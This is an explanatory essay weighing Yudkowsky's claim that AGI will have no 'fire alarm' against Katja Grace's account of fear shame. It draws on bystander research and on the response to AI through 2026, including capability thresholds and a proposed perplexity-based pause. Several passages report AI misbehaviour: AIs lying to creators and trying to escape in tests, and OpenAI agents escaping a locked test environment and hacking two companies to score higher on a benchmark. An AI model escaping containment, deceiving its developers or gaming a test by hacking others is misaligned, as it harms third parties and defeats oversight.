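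An earlier experiment by Fischer gives an idea of how much the level of danger matters. Participants watched a man become aggressive towards a woman, either alone or beside an actor who shrugged and did not want to get involved. According to the British Psychological Society, when the man was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with the actor. When he was a large brute, the figures were 44% and 40%. This supports Grace's view that people who are worried enough will often act despite the others, but it is less encouraging about dangers that remain ambiguous until late.

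Even if each person is less likely to help when others are present, a victim may still get help, as Philpot (2020) pointed out. In surveillance footage of public conflicts in three cities, at least one bystander intervened more than 90% of the time. In *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues (2019) had people divide money with someone in need. Each person gave less when others could also give, but the recipient ended up with more.

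Economists often explain the bystander effect as a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants somebody to help but prefers that someone else do it. Suppose that helping costs half a day's earnings, and that everyone loses the whole day's earnings if nobody helps. A person then loses the same amount on average by helping or not helping when there is a 50% chance that none of the others helps. With two people, each should therefore help 50% of the time. With five, each should help only about 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody helps rises from 25% to 42%. This calculation assumes that nobody is embarrassed or mistaken about the danger. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) defends this account with an experimental game.

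In *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect*, Thomas and colleagues (2016) tested people in a dilemma with these stakes. As the psychologist Steven Pinker described it in Behavioral Scientist (2025), participants imagined being merchants in a market whose owner sometimes needed one of them to do a chore. Those who heard about the chore privately from a messenger tended to volunteer, and the size of the group made little or no difference. Fewer volunteered when everyone heard about it at once over a loudspeaker, and in that case people in groups of five volunteered less than people in pairs.

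So common knowledge, which is what Yudkowsky wanted from a fire alarm, can make people less likely to act when only one of them is needed, but more likely to act when they need to act together. The Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) reports that people in a task where cooperating helped only if both took part cooperated about 15% of the time with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. Rival AI companies that would each pause only if the others did also need to act together. But if a neglected piece of safety research needs one willing person, a public alarm might leave everyone assuming that somebody else has started on it.

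None of this rules out embarrassment. In *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* (2016), a study in bars, people who had been drinking helped faster when others were present. We would expect this if self-consciousness usually slows people down, but alcohol has other effects too.

### From fear shame to "groupstruck"

Grace's own feelings at first seemed to support the fear shame hypothesis. During the pandemic she was embarrassed to wear a heavy-duty respirator among people without one, even when wearing it had no downside for her. But she then thought of many situations that felt similar and had nothing to do with looking afraid, such as wearing a cape in public, dancing before anyone else does, or correcting a professor's equation. She expected that getting up from a room full of people doing a questionnaire would feel much the same whether she had noticed smoke or what looked like hundred-dollar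 bills falling outside the window. In high school she once sat for probably tens of minutes while other students stuck needles into people's legs, horrified that she could not bring herself to tell a teacher.

She therefore adopted a friend's word, "groupstruck", for being hampered in any way by other people watching. She offered several explanations. People may worry about everything their behaviour might reveal, including gullibility or bad taste, or mainly fear looking weird. They may like doing what others do, or expect a penalty if they don't. Acting differently may also feel like making a scene, or like inviting a fight by telling the others they are wrong.

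In the explanation Grace developed furthest, someone who acts alone is implicitly asking the others to follow, because people who are together normally decide together what to do. If someone announces that they are going outside, whether the others come shows everyone how much standing the speaker has. A person who wants to leave without claiming any status has no good way to do it, since slipping out in silence also seems rude.

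Grace proposed a way to tell this apart from fear shame, which is to imagine leaving with the words, "I'm just going to go outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." Saying this should make leaving harder if people dread looking fearful, because it admits to the fear, but easier if they dread making a bid that others will ignore, because it excuses everyone from following. Grace's intuition was that it would be easier. This is only one person's intuition, but an experimenter could test it with a smoke-filled room and a scripted line.

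What people should correct for depends on whether they are hiding fear or avoiding standing out. If they hide fear, public discussion will lean towards calm. If they avoid standing out, it will lean towards whatever those around them think, and someone whose friends are all alarmed about AI may find it hard to say that they are not. Grace guessed that the pressure against showing fear was somewhat stronger overall, and clearly so in many cases, but that fear shame, or embarrassment about seeming afraid, was "maybe not a very natural category".

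### Remedies

Grace listed sixteen things that might help, many of them borrowed from her analysis of fire alarms. They fall into five groups.

| How it helps | Grace's suggestions |
|---|---|
| Standing out costs less | Someone goes first; listeners show that they won't judge; the concerned form a political side; respectable opinion shifts |
| People have another reason to act | Side benefits, such as good parties; a new framing; a clash with another habit, such as obeying the police |
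| The audience is smaller | Smaller rooms; talking to one person, then a few, then many |
| The evidence is easier to rely on | A slightly stronger case; evidence that people can cite |
| Someone has decided beforehand | Authorities who enforce caution; wardens; rules written from a distance; a personal trigger for action; a purpose-built alarm |

Going first helps most when nobody else has acted yet. In the threshold example, if nobody is willing to move alone, the whole group stays seated, however worried its members are. Grace added that the first person need not do anything dramatic, because someone who is always a little more worried than the others makes it easier for them to worry too. Turning a concern into a political cause also means people don't have to act alone, but she warned that this might make it harder for everyone to join in the end.

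Smaller groups help because it is easier to raise an awkward topic with one person than with five hundred. Grace guessed that participants would leave the smoke-filled room sooner if the questionnaire required them to exchange messages in pairs. She also suggested that organisers who expect people to be afraid to dissent should have them talk to one person before they face the whole group. If an auditorium audience were split into a hundred rooms of five, some groups would probably leave, and the others might see them go. Fischer and colleagues found that the bystander effect is weaker among people who know each other, which fits this advice.

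Grace's example of evidence people can cite was her survey finding that the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at about 5%. A figure like this helps a worried person speak up, but it doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for acting.

Wardens deal with both problems. A person whose job is to order an evacuation does not look timid when giving the order, and cannot assume that somebody else will give it. For AI, Grace imagined a company employee who monitors analyses of how safe different projects are and has the authority to halt them, under rules written well in advance. Of all her suggestions, this one has the best support from both the evacuation studies and the bystander research, though a company would have to give its warden real power to stop profitable work.

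Her advice to individuals was more modest. She suggested they ask whether they would be embarrassed to express deep concern about AI to the people around them, and if so, adjust how concerned they are. They can practise voicing slightly embarrassing worries, which makes it easier for others to do the same, and respond to other people's odd-sounding worries with curiosity instead of laughter. She also thought it worth checking whether their embarrassment is a sign that they really are doing something embarrassing.

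Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the essay for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of work in the field. He enjoyed it and recognised much of his own work in its incremental methods, but thought of that work as producing better evidence and fitting arguments to particular audiences. He added that he might now look for ways to reduce fear shame instead. Better evidence and arguments suit people who sincerely believe the smoke is steam, as the experiment's subjects said they did. They would do less for people who are already worried and are waiting for someone else to act first.

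## Has the response to AI since 2021 borne either of them out?

Yudkowsky made two claims that events could contradict. He said that no agreed sign would come before AGI, and that people would stay about as unsure of its date as they were when he wrote until very near its arrival. Grace had no view on whether an alarm would come, but expected concern to rise gradually as the evidence changed.

Grace's prediction is easier to satisfy than Yudkowsky's, because she also allowed for concern falling, as it did among her colleagues after the bang in the square. The response would clearly have counted against her only if concern had stayed flat for years while AI advanced, or if a single event had convinced nearly everyone.

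### Abilities that were supposed to come last

Yudkowsky wrote that in the last years or months before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a truly sensible conversation. Sceptics can no longer make either point. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, and wrote that an AI had generated the main ideas. By then ChatGPT had been holding sensible conversations for four years.

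Yudkowsky had assumed that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI. After ChatGPT came out, a reader commenting on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* asked whether ChatGPT was therefore an AGI, or whether they were wrong to find it smart. If AGI has still not arrived, a sign he expected only with AGI came at least four years early. This counts against his account of the period just before AGI, but it hardly weakens his claim that AGI has no fire alarm, because people saw the sign and still disagreed about what it meant.

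Yudkowsky's prediction about uncertainty did less well. In surveys by Grace and her colleagues, researchers' combined forecast put a 50% chance on machines doing all tasks by 2060 when they were asked in 2022, and by 2047 when they were asked a year later. Researchers stuck in the same state of uncertainty would not have moved their forecast by thirteen years in a single year. But in 2023 they also gave a 10% chance by 2027, so the range of plausible dates was still decades wide. Yudkowsky had allowed that people might come to say AGI was getting closer without knowing how close it was, and this is roughly what happened.

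### Was 2023 the alarm?

In late 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people who worried about AI had wrongly assumed everyone else would ignore the danger. He pointed to an open letter asking companies to pause the training of the most powerful models, a statement on extinction signed by leading AI scientists, a summit on AI safety in the United Kingdom and an executive order by President Biden. All of these came while AI was still fairly harmless. Barnett thought the timing showed that the new language models had prompted these responses more than campaigners had.

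Barnett traced the mistake partly to an older scenario of Yudkowsky's, in which a small team builds an AI in a basement and nobody outside notices until it is too late. In that scenario, governments would be unlikely to regulate AI because they could not see it being developed. Barnett expected AI to improve visibly over years, and rules to become stricter as it did. He gave a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models before 2035.

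A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, went further, writing that Yudkowsky had been wrong and there had been a fire alarm. A second commenter replied that the concern might last only about a year, and that if dangerous AI then arrived two to four years later, people might dismiss it as a stale problem from 2023. The first thought the public would probably grow more worried as companies released stronger systems. The second answered that worry about Covid had dropped much faster than the danger had.

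The extinction statement is the best candidate for an alarm, because its organisers tried to make it one. The Center for AI Safety, which published it in May 2023, wrote in the preamble that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI. The statement was meant to open up discussion and to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts" who took those risks seriously, which is almost exactly what Yudkowsky said a fire alarm does. But the signatories agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and did not say what anyone should do.

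The measures Barnett listed had mixed outcomes. No leading company paused training for the six months that the open letter requested. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The British summit led to others, but the organisers dropped "safety" from the name. Governments met for an AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing declaration. The institute that the British government set up in 2023 to test advanced models still exists, now called the AI Security Institute.

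Public worry also lasted. The Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited.

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |

Concern jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release and then stayed level, rather than fading as the second commenter had feared it might. The question covers every kind of worry, from jobs to privacy, so it is a poor measure of fear of AGI in particular.

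### What researchers believe

Surveys of AI researchers bear more directly on AGI. Grace wrote in 2021 that machine-learning researchers picked at random "agree that there is a serious risk", and cited her survey's 5% median for extremely bad outcomes. That median does not quite support her claim, because half of the respondents gave 5% or less, and a researcher can answer 5% without considering the risk serious or changing their work. The median was also 5% in both 2016 and 2023, so it does not show growing alarm.

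Other answers in the 2023 survey are closer to what she claimed. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, so many respondents were both hopeful and worried.

The best evidence for Grace's slow steps is the growing share of researchers who thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it had. That share rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% by the summer of 2022 and 70% in 2023. Most of the change came before ChatGPT, and no single event accounts for it.

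### From a shrug to a slowdown

Yudkowsky did not think any of this mattered much. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses harmful or alarming incidents that might prompt people to act. He and Soares recalled that around 2010 some people argued that the world would surely notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. By August 2025, they wrote, AIs had done both in tests, and the response had been "a collective shrug".

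They thought these signs had come in the least worrying form possible, because the AIs misbehaved only some of the time, in contrived experiments, and might have been playing a role. Each later attempt would no longer be news. They also thought the danger would not grow in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not do a tenth of the damage. A disaster that people survived would almost certainly involve a fairly weak AI, and companies could then argue that the remedy was a smarter one.

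Events in 2026 tested the idea that the public would react to AI incidents with indifference. Barnett had quoted a fictional scenario, written by Marius Hobbhahn in 2022, in which one AI tries to escape its data centre, another hacks a large cluster of computers, and the public forgets the incidents as quickly as it would an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had objected that people would react more strongly to harm from a technology that was new, poorly understood and improving every year.

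In a similar case in July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training.

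Schubert was right about this case. It also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation of why people shrugged before, because this time the agents had broken into real companies and nobody could dismiss the incident as a contrived experiment.

The pair had also predicted that a shock would help only if people were already prepared to use it. They noted that Covid did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although many experts had wanted tighter controls. After the September 11 attacks, by contrast, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to.

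American legislation on AI followed this pattern, but the response fit the shock better. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that would override state laws. Representative Lori Trahan joined him, and LawAI, a legal research institute, reported that she gave the Mythos announcement as a motive. The announcement helped because Obernolte already had a bill for her to support. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that the two introduced the core of their draft as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with four cosponsors from both parties.

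### Permission without a plan

Five days later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They warned that AI systems able to automate AI research might improve faster than people could understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress. As Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

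Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz quoted a tally from the first evening in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, kept quiet or not yet heard of the letter. But they had less reason than most people to fear looking foolish, because their own bosses had signed it.

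The nearest thing to a fire alarm came on September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed in public. Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Berkowitz wrote in a second article, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

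On September 12, four rivals who stood to lose money from a slowdown called for one. This did a lot to make concern about AI socially safe, which is half of what Yudkowsky wanted from a fire alarm, because an ordinary researcher could hardly seem eccentric for saying the same thing afterward.

Two days later, however, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he was telling reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He had become more willing to acknowledge the danger but still opposed most of what others wanted to do about it.

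Critics also began accusing worried people less of foolishness than of ulterior motives. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the July letter, complained in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that some people assumed anyone asking for safety rules wanted to hobble competitors or advertise their products. He knew other signatories and thought they were sincere. This shift fits Grace's broader idea of being groupstruck better than fear shame, since people can dread looking like salesmen as much as looking scared.

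The suspicion has some basis. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objected to letting the industry police itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought Trump foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation either. When Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Terry (2026) reported a chilly response outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

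By late 2026, a great many people had permission to voice concern about AI, and they argued for different things. In Senator Gounardes' *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, legislators who wrote some of the strictest state AI laws asked the companies to immediately negotiate a joint framework that outsiders could verify. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared laws up to June 2026, found that governments still disagreed about basic definitions and whom the rules should cover.

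Yudkowsky's account leaves out the incentive each company may have to keep racing even if the others slow down. The July signatories wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, which Axios compared to a prisoner's dilemma. If each company would gain most by racing while the others slowed down, even perfect common knowledge of the danger would not make any of them stop. They would also need a way to catch and punish cheating. Common knowledge is enough only if every company would prefer to slow down once the others did. The chief executives' statements suggest that they would, but nobody can confirm this without the sort of verification that the state lawmakers asked for.

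### Building an alarm

Grace ended her essay by advising people who wanted a fire alarm for AI to make one. She advised them to find measurable benchmarks that leave little to personal judgement, and to do so early, before anyone has a reason to skew them. They should then get authorities to agree on what each benchmark means and which precautions should follow, and publish how far away each benchmark is. She also suggested, less seriously, that alarms could blare from every building when GPT-7 arrived, until someone had checked that it was safe.

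The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had already proposed signs to watch for, which he called "canaries", and self-driving cars were among them. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the EA Forum, objected that there might not be much time between these signs and AGI. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but hardly anyone has treated them as a signal to act, and nobody had agreed in advance to do so. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had anticipated this problem and suggested that even an arbitrary advance in AI could serve as an alarm if people had practised responding to it, as they do in fire drills.

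*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed the missing response. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and tell the others, who would pause similar work until adequate precautions were in place. The paper cited a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that companies should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous abilities.

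Companies have since adopted capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have promised to take certain precautions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model could reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said it would then halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection.

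In 2026 OpenAI gave this rating to GPT-6 Astra and then to its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute supported the rating on December 1, when GPT-6.2 Astra was already publicly available. Both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had disclosed a pause in the training and evaluation of the company's top models in September. But their essay named no outside body to check such decisions, and the rating placed no duty on anyone else. OpenAI had built something like an internal alarm, and it also decided when it was safe to resume.

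Pachocki proposed a shared alarm on November 22. It would be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after the first and longest stage of its training. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, on private computer code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. When it reached about 0.76, models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on limits and would not cross the first until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

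This is close to what Grace described. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed it as a good candidate for one measure among several. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's figures but listing several drawbacks. Each company tests its models on its own code, so their numbers are not comparable. Perplexity also does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability.

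| What Grace asked for | OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating | Pachocki's perplexity limits |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark set early | Yes | Proposed, but not yet agreed |
| Little room for judgement | No, OpenAI interprets the tests | Yes within one company, no between companies |
| A precaution settled beforehand | A halt until safeguards are specified | A halt until monitoring improves |
| Authorities who back it | None with power over OpenAI | None in OpenAI's proposal |

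Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress. Among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thought far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

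Grace wrote that the measure behind an alarm "needn't be accurate at all", provided people had agreed beforehand to heed it. This seems right for fires, since schools evacuate even for burnt toast. But a company, unlike a fire, can change its behaviour to avoid setting off the alarm. Under a perplexity limit, it would have every reason to put its effort into reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan warned might be the more dangerous path. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also suggests tracking how much AI research AIs do themselves, how well people oversee them, and how companies divide up their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check the figures from inside the company, which would make them harder to game.
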